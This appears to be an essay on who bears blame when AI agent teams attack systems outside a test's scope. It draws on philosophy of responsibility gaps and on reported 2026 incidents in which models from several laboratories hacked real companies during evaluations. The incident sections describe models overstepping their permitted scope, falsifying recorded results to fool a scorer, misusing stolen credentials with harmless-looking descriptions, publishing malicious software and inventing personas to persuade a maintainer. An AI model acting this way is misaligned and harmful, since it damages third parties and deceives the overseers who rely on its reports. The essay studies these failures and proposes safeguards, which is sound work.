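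Suppose the bookshop's way of working gave a 90 per cent chance of attacking the supplier, and looking up who runs each machine would have cut this to 10 per cent. If the lookups added a cost of 5 and $N$ is 100, the score is $0.8\times0.95$, or 0.76. If the agents had no way to look anything up or tell one another what they found, the score would be close to zero.

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in the fishermen's position, because the attack would have gone ahead if any one of them had dropped out. But they could coordinate and veto one another's plans on the message board, so agreeing to stay away from the company would have taken little effort, and the group's score could be high. The measure depends on what a group could have arranged, regardless of whether its members would have wanted to.

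Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each member's share is the average amount that member adds to the blame when the group is assembled one member at a time, taken over every possible order. If any one of the bookshop's four agents could have arranged the lookups at the same cost, each receives a quarter of 0.76, or 0.19. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these shares add up to the group's total.

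The shares also shrink as the list of people and components grows. If the designer could have arranged the lookups just as easily, adding the designer to the group cuts every share to about 0.15, even though the agents' actions are unchanged. The formula does not determine who belongs on the list. It also assumes that each agent acts only once, whereas agents in a security test act many times and can change course after reading one another's messages.

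### What investigators could trace after the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to get the facts these measures require. METR and its partner from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most entries were pieces of files that the agents had split up to share, and about 63,000 were messages.

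#### Incomplete records

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took a random sample of messages and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then provided almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the board.

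With this larger set, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and the probable author of six more. They also learned from it that they had fundamentally misunderstood who had delegated work to whom. Until the third visit, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised hundreds of others.

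The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests against known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but one was off by about nine hours. Errors that large could make two agents' actions appear in the wrong order.

#### Records that the agents changed

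In at least 96 transcripts (just over 7 per cent), agents falsified the recorded result of some of their actions. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the benchmark's scorer rather than human investigators. But METR could not rule out subtler changes, and its early search for deception had missed the falsification altogether.

The board's records had weaknesses too. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator-level access to the system hosting the board, though METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any important way. Any agent could also post under another's name, and on 13 July one admitted that it had done so by accident and triggered an action. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check that the same agent had sent them. By the end of the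 day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. One recipient apparently acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

#### AI agents as investigators

People could not have read so much material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analyzing agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one summary, an analyzing agent did not make clear that the agent it was studying had acted maliciously and deceptively when it used stolen credentials and gave its changes a harmless-looking description.

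Some of the attackers had run on the same model. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. It thinks a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. It is less confident in its account of this incident than of simpler ones.

#### Questions outside the agreement

The investigators could not test what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. They could not question or rerun the internal model that most of the attackers ran on because OpenAI had deactivated it. Any measure of an individual agent's responsibility would therefore rest on guesses, such as whether another agent would have found the weakness in Hugging Face's server if the one that found it had not.

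OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or how well the company had investigated the incident. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the account noted otherwise.

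The investigation could therefore establish much about which agents passed work to which others and what they knew, but it did not assess the checks that should have stopped them. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to verify it.

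## Whether anyone is to blame when no component decided

The supplier might learn exactly how the bookshop's agents came to attack its orders server and still not know whom to blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being blamed. They mean moral blame. Legal liability follows its own rules, and a court may make a firm pay for harm that was nobody's moral fault.

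Suppose a testing firm built and runs the team of four agents. A designer at the firm laid out the pipeline, a test leader started the run, and the bookshop's manager signed the rules of engagement.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

The argument for a gap runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if that person had control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
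2. No human had both control and knowledge when the team settled on the supplier's server.
3. AI agents cannot deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the attack.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that only individual humans and AI agents can deserve blame. Anyone who thinks a company can deserve blame will reject that assumption.

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. People usually blame the operator when a machine works as its maker specified, and the maker when it doesn't. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The operating manual, whether written or understood, transfers control from the maker to the operator by letting the operator predict what the machine will do. Matthias argues that machines that keep learning while in use break this arrangement,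 because neither party can predict them. One example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business.

Language models do not usually learn during a security test the way the lift does. But Matthias also thinks a person cannot supervise a machine that has information the person lacks, or that works too fast to follow, and both can be true of agent teams. The bookshop's reconnaissance agent had read that a supplier ran the orders server. Nobody at the testing firm knew this, but anyone there could have looked it up in the same public records before the attack. Matthias's argument covers people who could not have controlled a machine, but not people who could have and didn't try.

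In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow applies similar reasoning to an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not predict what it would learn, and they may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer sent the weapon into battle but did not control its choice of target, if the choice was really its own. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but cannot bear full responsibility. He concludes that using these weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.

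In Sparrow's argument, the humans escape blame because the machine made its own decision with full knowledge of the situation. No agent in the bookshop's team decided whether the server was a permitted target, so the humans can't escape blame on that ground. Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. The bookshop team's attack seems more like a stray shell than a weapon that picks its own victims, which would make the test leader responsible. Sparrow's argument fits the Hugging Face attack better, since some of the agents there recognised that the company was off limits and attacked it anyway.

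### Many hands and responsibility voids

A responsibility gap is easy to confuse with the problem of many hands, which Thompson described in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Officials contribute to a government's decisions in so many ways that it is hard to say which of them are morally responsible, and for how much, even though some may well be at fault.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse officials often give that someone else would have done the same thing if they hadn't. If that excused one official, it would excuse all of them, and nobody would be responsible. An agent that joined the Hugging Face attack because its peers were already attacking had no better excuse.

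Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), define a responsibility void as an outcome of several people's actions for which none of them is responsible. In their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

- the person can plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong
- the person's action was a cause of the outcome
- the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

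On their test, an action is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. Each vote in an 11–0 election is therefore a cause.

A void can arise when people have to guess what others will do. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each has to guess between a station and a café. If they guess differently, neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had an option that was more likely to succeed. A void can also arise when everyone has a false but justified belief that leads them to rule out what then goes wrong.

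Moral rules can also create a void. In the discursive dilemma, a member could have helped to block the group's decision by voting against a premise they believed. Philip Pettit treats such a vote as impermissible, so on his view no member had an acceptable alternative. Braham and van Hees think strategic voting is often reasonable, so they find no void. In an earlier draft, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), they called it too quick to infer from cases like Thompson's and Pettit's that individual responsibility fails in principle.

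| Problem | What goes wrong | When it would arise in the bookshop example |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several people contributed, and it is hard to tell who is at fault | The designer, the test leader and the manager each left the question of ownership to someone else |
| Responsibility gap | A machine's behaviour escaped every human's control and knowledge | The team attacked in a way that no competent person could have anticipated or prevented |
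| Responsibility void | People's choices combined into an outcome for which none of them meets the conditions | All three people had good reason to believe that a working check was in place, and were wrong |

The example as described looks like a case of many hands. Nobody told any of the three people that the team checked ownership, so believing that it did would have been an unjustified assumption.

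Responsibility can also fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees imagine a hiring committee that is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie until the chair votes for Ben. Ben and Alice work in the same field, and Charlie works in another. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring someone in Alice's field, but not for it hiring a man.

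Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure with at least three possible outcomes can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if one person is a dictator over the whole procedure. Without a dictator, some combination of choices and beliefs will produce a void or fragmentation, though the theorem does not imply that every shared decision will. They would rather accept fragmentation. In the bookshop case, the designer would be to blame for the missing check and the test leader for starting the run without it, but neither would be to blame for every aspect of the attack. A firm that always wanted one person to blame for the whole of an attack would have to let that person decide on every target.

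### What the people should have known

The requirement that a person knew the relevant facts is too strict, because people are often to blame for not finding out. Thompson holds that ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Failing to foresee a subordinate's particular mistake does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

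A competent designer would have expected the bookshop's team to come across a third-party system eventually, even without knowing about the supplier. Under Thompson's standard, the designer is therefore responsible for building a pipeline in which no component had to check ownership. The test leader is also responsible if they read the exclusion and never asked how the team would apply it. The manager has a better excuse because they put the exclusion in writing, although the shop presumably knew who handled its orders and could have listed the server.

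#### Why testing each agent is not enough

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* that finding every agent safe in tests, which designers might cite in their defence, does not make the whole system responsible. Agents can each respect human values and still interpret the same message differently. For example, two self-driving vehicles warned to slow down because of road conditions may respond inconsistently. Hu and colleagues reviewed ten representative uses of agent teams, including software development and financial trading. They found only partial support for agreement between agents in nine of them, and no safeguards against hostile behaviour in any.

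Hu and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean a quality of the system, roughly its capacity to keep to human values while pursuing its goals, as confirmed by measurement. A team could have this quality and still cause a harm that was nobody's fault. Their argument is relevant to blame because it changes what a competent designer should know. Experiments have since supported it. In Xu and colleagues' office simulations, for instance, models that seldom overstepped their limits when working alone did so far more often in hierarchies. A designer in 2026 who tests only the individual agents therefore has a weak excuse for being surprised by how the team behaves.

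Solozobov argues that a firm may be able to show that it followed its procedures and still be unable to reconstruct how a decision came about. Solozobov judges that a system of fixed rules inherently provides five of the six kinds of evidence a reconstruction needs, while a team of AI agents provides none in full. This comparison is based on system designs, not data from real systems, but it suggests that in some apparent responsibility gaps, someone was at fault and the records are too incomplete to show it.

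An inquiry can also make it appear that no one was at fault by declining to judge individuals. Thompson gives the example of the 9/11 Commission, which said that it did not aim to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have torn the commission apart. The report therefore blamed no individuals, but this is not evidence that none were at fault.

#### Blame for the attack or only for the deployment

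A defender of the gap can accept all this and still hold that no one is to blame for the attack itself. The designer is to blame for a careless design, but the design would have been just as careless if the shop had no outside suppliers and the team had never attacked anyone. Matthias allows for this kind of blame, noting that a maker might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings, but treats it as separate from responsibility for what the lift does.

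The defender's reply is more convincing for some harms than others. People usually blame a careless person for the harm that made the carelessness dangerous. A driver who doesn't look before turning is to blame for hitting a cyclist, not just for failing to look. Leaving out an ownership check is dangerous mainly because the team may attack somebody else's machine, and that is what happened. If the exploit agent had instead invented a way to use the shop's systems for fraud, the missing check would have had little to do with the harm, and the reply would be stronger.

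Sparrow's own conclusion also weakens the argument. If it is wrong to deploy a weapon because nobody could answer for what it does, then a commander who deploys it anyway deliberately does something wrong. The commander controls whether to send the weapon, even if they don't control which target it picks.

Thompson accepts that even after an inquiry has blamed every person as far as it fairly can, the damage may be out of proportion to all their errors combined. Few people who approved another run of OpenAI's tests would have imagined an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face, but after the 27 June warning they had less excuse for not expecting some kind of escape.

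Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to watch for faults in an organisation's structure and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, it is clear who is to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. They have to be independent enough to resist pressure and close enough to the work to understand it, and Thompson admits that these requirements conflict. At the testing firm, the pipeline's designer would probably understand it best, but would also have the most to lose by finding a fault in it.

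### Whether an AI agent can deserve blame

Sparrow excuses machines because he thinks blame makes sense only where punishment does. An owner could dock a robot's wages, restrain it or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that gave people reason to feel sympathy, or remorse if they later found it innocent. OpenAI deactivated the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but by this standard that was not punishment unless the model could suffer from it.

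Braham and van Hees's condition is less demanding because it does not mention suffering. The Hugging Face agents' written reasoning is some evidence that they could plan and distinguish permitted from forbidden actions, though a model can produce the right words about a rule without understanding why it matters. The claim that AI agents cannot be blamed is therefore weaker for these agents than for the robots of 2007, and people who disagree about it may be using different tests for blame.

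Even if AI agents could deserve blame, most of the bookshop's agents would not, because they had too little information. The orchestrator would be the most likely to deserve it, because it had the rules and could have asked who ran the server.

### Blaming the organisation

List and Pettit have argued that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, with judgements that differ from those of its members. In their later work, they argue that a group is fit to be blamed if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the evidence, and controls which one it takes. Pettit uses this idea to address the gap in responsibility he finds in the discursive dilemma, arguing that a committee can be responsible for a decision even if no member is.

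The testing firm plausibly meets these conditions. It chose to sell tests run by AI agents, employed people who could assess the risks, and could have withheld the product until it had an ownership check. The firm can therefore be blamed as a group agent. The team of four AI agents is harder to blame in this way, because it never formed a judgement about who ran the server, and punishing a group made up only of AI agents raises the same doubts as punishing a single one.

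Thompson argues that blaming only the firm is a mistake because it makes every member equally blameworthy or excuses them all. People inside the organisation also bear the consequences, whether or not the firm is a moral agent. The supplier can ask for compensation or reform without settling that question. Blaming the firm is most useful in addition to blaming the designer or the test leader, since the firm can change its procedures after both have left.

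Christian List has applied the theory to AI. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a critical comment on his argument, List would have regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers had designed it to be moral, or if an agreement transferred liability to someone who could bear it. The comment objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that a transfer agreement can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. If the testing firm signed such an agreement, it would be clear who had to answer for the attack. But signing would not put the firm at fault, and if selling the test without an ownership check was wrong, the firm would be at fault whether or not it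 signed.

### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers think the debate exaggerates the problem. Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a special responsibility gap, arguing that people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to take in new technology. Peter Königs asks those who believe in such gaps to specify when they occur and explain why anyone should worry about them.

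A real gap could occur in a variant of the bookshop example. Suppose the designer had included an ownership check, the test leader had confirmed that it worked, and the manager had supplied a list of the shop's servers. Suppose also that the supplier had taken over the orders server that morning without telling anyone, and the public records still showed the shop as its operator. The team would then attack an out-of-scope server, although nobody at the firm or the shop had been careless. Any fault would lie with the supplier for not announcing the change, and if the supplier had no reason to expect a test, perhaps nobody would be to blame.

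Societies already accept some accidents without blaming anyone. Matthias observes that when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, people do not blame the technician, and they share the cost through taxes or insurance. The supplier in the variant could likewise receive an explanation, an apology and payment for repairs without proving that anyone deserved blame, but there would be no culprit. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, calls the desire for someone to face a sanction or apologise understandable, but that desire may have no proper target.

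Sparrow's reasons for worrying are stronger in war, where the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. For security tests, the more important reason to hold someone responsible is probably deterrence. Braham and van Hees point out that when responsibility always falls on somebody, decision-makers have a reason to prevent the harm from happening again. A testing firm that could describe every scope violation as an unforeseeable result of its agents' behavior would have less reason to pay for an ownership check.

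### The moral crumple zone

People who want someone to blame may also pick the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

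Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters that set off the accident. Yet newspapers blamed human error, and an official commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. A person in a moral crumple zone may have made mistakes, as these operators did, but takes blame that belongs partly to those who designed and ran the system.

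Someone who approves an agent team's actions can easily end up in the same position. Suppose a junior employee at the testing firm approves the attack on the orders server after reading a request that doesn't say who runs the server. The employee's name is then the only human name beside the attack in the log, and the firm can truthfully tell the supplier that a person authorised it. The employee had control, because refusing would have stopped the attack, but didn't know who ran the server. Sparrow has the same worry about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe.

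Not every approver is in a crumple zone. An employee who saw the supplier's name in the request and approved it anyway would deserve much of the blame. So would one who knew the request didn't identify who ran the server and had time to ask, but didn't bother. The operators in the GTG-1002 campaign were not in a crumple zone either, however brief their reviews, because they knew they had no permission. To judge an approver fairly, an investigator would need to know what the request contained, how many other requests arrived that day, and whether the firm would have tolerated a refusal that delayed the test.

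A firm could protect its junior staff by deciding in advance that someone more senior will take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does. A director of the testing firm could do this for the agent team. Unlike the junior employee, the director would have accepted responsibility knowingly and could fund better checks. Accepting it would not put the director at fault for an attack that nobody could have prevented. But a director who accepted it without asking how the team confirmed who ran each server would have been careless, and would deserve some of the blame for the attack on the supplier.

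## How laboratories and outside evaluators shared control of tests that hit real systems

In the bookshop example, the designer and the test leader work for the same firm, so the firm can at least find out what each of them did. AI laboratories often hire outside evaluators to test their models, so the people who write the prompt, build the network and read the logs may work for different organisations. In 2026, models from four laboratories attacked real companies in tests that one evaluator, Irregular, built.

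Anthropic and OpenAI describe these tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden flag. Laboratories use them before releasing a model to measure its hacking skill, so they switch off its usual safety filters.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, from January, in a longer assessment of the models' behaviour. The four incidents spanned seven runs, because the same company was attacked in four runs of one exercise. In every run, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

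Each run used a single instance of a model and lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Although no other agents were involved, the model and two companies each controlled part of the targeting decision.

| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did to real systems | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and could not end the task | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's data | It used up its budget |
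| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not get the flag from the simulated target | Downloaded a real company's user data and, in one run, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It looked for a way in through a public software repository | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used one company's leaked credentials | The session timed out |
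| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into one company's systems | It recognised that the company was real |

One of the faults was in Anthropic's own evaluation software and did not involve Irregular. When Opus 4.6 determined that its task had become impossible, it tried to end the run, but the fault kept the command from working. It tried seven more times. The internal research model also had no way to stop. When Anthropic replayed that model's run and offered it a way to quit without penalty, the model abandoned the task every time, within four turns of finding its target gone.

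### A fictional company with a real company's name

The Opus 4.7 incident shows most clearly how the two companies and the model divided control.

Irregular set the target. According to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, its engineers invented a company name that turned out to match a real web domain. They normally check invented names against existing companies and websites, but the check missed this little-known domain.

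Nobody fully set the scope. Anthropic says its prompt did not limit where Opus 4.7 could look for the flag. Irregular says the model's instructions included the target's name and its addresses on Irregular's internal network. Both accounts may be true, because telling a model where to find its target does not forbid it to look elsewhere. If Opus 4.7 did have those addresses, it had a reason to doubt that a public website was the target.

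The open connection was in Irregular's environment. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew the internet was reachable. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Irregular could have closed the connection, and Anthropic could have checked it before the tests began.

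Nobody was watching the tests closely enough to intervene. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from such tests, after they had finished. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It also says that ordinary monitoring tools flag the attacks a model is supposed to make as well.

#### What the model decided

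In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions on the simulated target, then searched more widely and found the real company. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company's system was real but carried on.

In two of the runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It chose the target in those runs, because it wrongly decided that the attack was permitted and acted on that decision. In the other runs, it seems to have assumed permission because the company was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. The bookshop's exploit agent made the same kind of assumption. The two companies had no reason to ask whether a real website was in scope as long as they believed the model could not reach one.

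The model could recognise that it lacked permission when pressed, but its reasoning rarely addressed the issue unprompted. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the run, the reasoning included questions about who owned the system or who had authorised the attack only 1.5 per cent of the time. When the model was asked directly whether it was authorised, 75 per cent of its replies were yes. When it was then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, its answer was always that it was not authorised.

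Anthropic then changed what the model could see at that stage of the run. With the transcript unaltered, Opus 4.7 acted on the real site in about 69 per cent of replays, though in most of those replays it only read pages or data. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old left the rate almost unchanged, at about 67 per cent. A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero.

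The model had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of that did not help. It lacked a clear sign that nobody had authorised the attack. The percentages come from replays of part of one run, with another Claude model simulating the website's replies, so they may not carry over to other tests. But the replays suggest that one sentence from either company could have prevented the attack.

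Using a different name or closing the connection would probably have prevented it too, so under Chockler and Halpern's measure, neither company's mistake reduces the other's responsibility.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The models had been told they were offline, so they had "arguably reasonably" taken the real internet for a simulation. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

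In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' behaviour. The September assessment went further and called the behaviour misaligned, because the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic said its July claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote.

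During its run, Mythos 5 clearly described what it was seeing as a sign of the real internet in about 1 per cent of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same results, one at a time, to fresh instances of the model, they judged 79 per cent to be from real systems. Hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm but did not significantly change its actions. It gave up its original plan only when told outright that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

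The internal research model's decision to stop after recognising a real company was encouraging, but it may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

The new explanation also changes who is accountable for what. Both companies had a part in the network and the misunderstanding about it, but only Anthropic trained the models. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries, for instance by accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without these exercises, which employees found much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

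The publication Effort concluded that Anthropic and Irregular bear all the responsibility, according to AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches*. That may well be right, since a company is also responsible for training a reckless model. Effort also argued that the cause was poor security and not the models, because the attacks stopped once engineers told the models not to attack real systems. Anthropic's results support this less clearly. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it read, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

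Anthropic later built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside a stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and in the harmful runs the models said they thought at least part of the situation was fake, so the rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test. They still cast doubt on Anthropic's suggestion in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

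### One evaluator and four laboratories

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that something similar had happened in its tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its model, also wrongly told that it was offline, had exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside organisation during one of Irregular's tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company would publish a full retrospective after its investigation. A letter to Meta on a U.S. Senate (2026) website included a question about how laboratories authorise weaker safeguards for a test, which is under their own control.

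Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during one of Irregular's tests in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, according to a report that Willison (2026) quotes.

In its August post, Irregular describes all the disclosures as the same underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the affair is mostly about managing a supplier, not about four laboratories losing control of four models. The open connection was a shared cause. But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents used a different fictional scenario, so a single scenario cannot explain them all. An open connection also cannot explain why a model that knew it had reached a real company kept attacking it.

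Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not make several attacks one incident. He also found that Irregular's post gave three incompatible explanations for why a test name matched a real domain: a human mistake, a domain too obscure to find, and the possibility that somebody registers a domain after the test is designed. Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run would directly address only the last of these. It would not have prevented the Mythos 5 incident, because the model published its software under a name that nobody was using. Names that no outsider can register would be safer.

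The post did not give the total number of incidents, and Woodward said that an outside reader could not check anything in it. The post does say, at least in its current version, that the victims were notified, so one of The Record's complaints, that Irregular had not said whether they were, seems mistaken.

Irregular was also the only organisation that could see runs from more than one laboratory. It says that models from several customers targeted the same real domain. In one run, Opus 4.7 found that other users had already got into the company's system, and Anthropic suspects that they were other AI agents. The company may have been attacked more times than any one laboratory knew.

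Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether the problem had affected other clients. Irregular later confirmed that it had told the relevant developers in late July, and Google turned out to be one of them. In its August post, Irregular wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google's confirmation came weeks after that post.

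### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. The developers' filters were off. AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models on two simulated networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across ten of the attempts.

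Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Counting runs gives a better comparison than counting actions because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

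The prompt was clearer than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI, it identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. But it did not tell the agents what they could do on the internet, where they most needed a rule. AISI says it had not been clear before that models trained for safety needed such a rule. Mistakes in some prompts also led agents to think that the task could not be solved within its limits, though agents also misbehaved in some runs without such mistakes.

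The agents ran separately, but one left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and files it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another laboratory's agent had left exposed. An investigator with only OpenAI's records might not be able to tell where that credential came from.

It is easier to say who should be held accountable for this test than for Irregular's, because AISI set the task, opened the internet connection and monitored the network. AISI acknowledges that it judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The laboratories let AISI, as a trusted tester, switch off their filters.

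Newer models may not make such tests safer. In September, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models did.

### Who found the violations and how long it took

| Test | When it happened | Who found the problem | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
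| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | September |
| OpenAI | May, according to Constantin | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | May, according to Constantin | Irregular, which told developers in late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular, which told developers in late July | 18 September |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | AISI, on 28 July | 4 August |

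Within about three days, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had set up monitoring to keep the agents within the scope of the test.

The violations in Irregular's tests went unnoticed for months. Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. It found three incidents within two days of starting its review, which suggests the evidence would have been fairly easy to find earlier. Its first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Anthropic found that incident while gathering material for METR's planned independent investigation. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

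Laboratories and evaluators could not rely on victims to report problems. Anthropic tried to contact the first three organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed the intrusion. AISI notified GitHub, where much of its agents' activity took place, before publishing, and worked with GitHub to warn the users the agents had contacted.

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI each took about a week to tell the public once they knew, while Google took about seven weeks. The speed of public disclosure is a poor measure of how well an organisation treated its victims, though, because it can notify them privately first.

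### New duties for evaluators

On 31 August, Anthropic announced practices that it follows itself and now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker safeguards. Tests should run without internet access by default, and somebody should verify before each test that access is off. The evaluator should have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. Every prompt should list the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. A monitor that has been given the scope should watch the whole run, and the run should end if the model oversteps.

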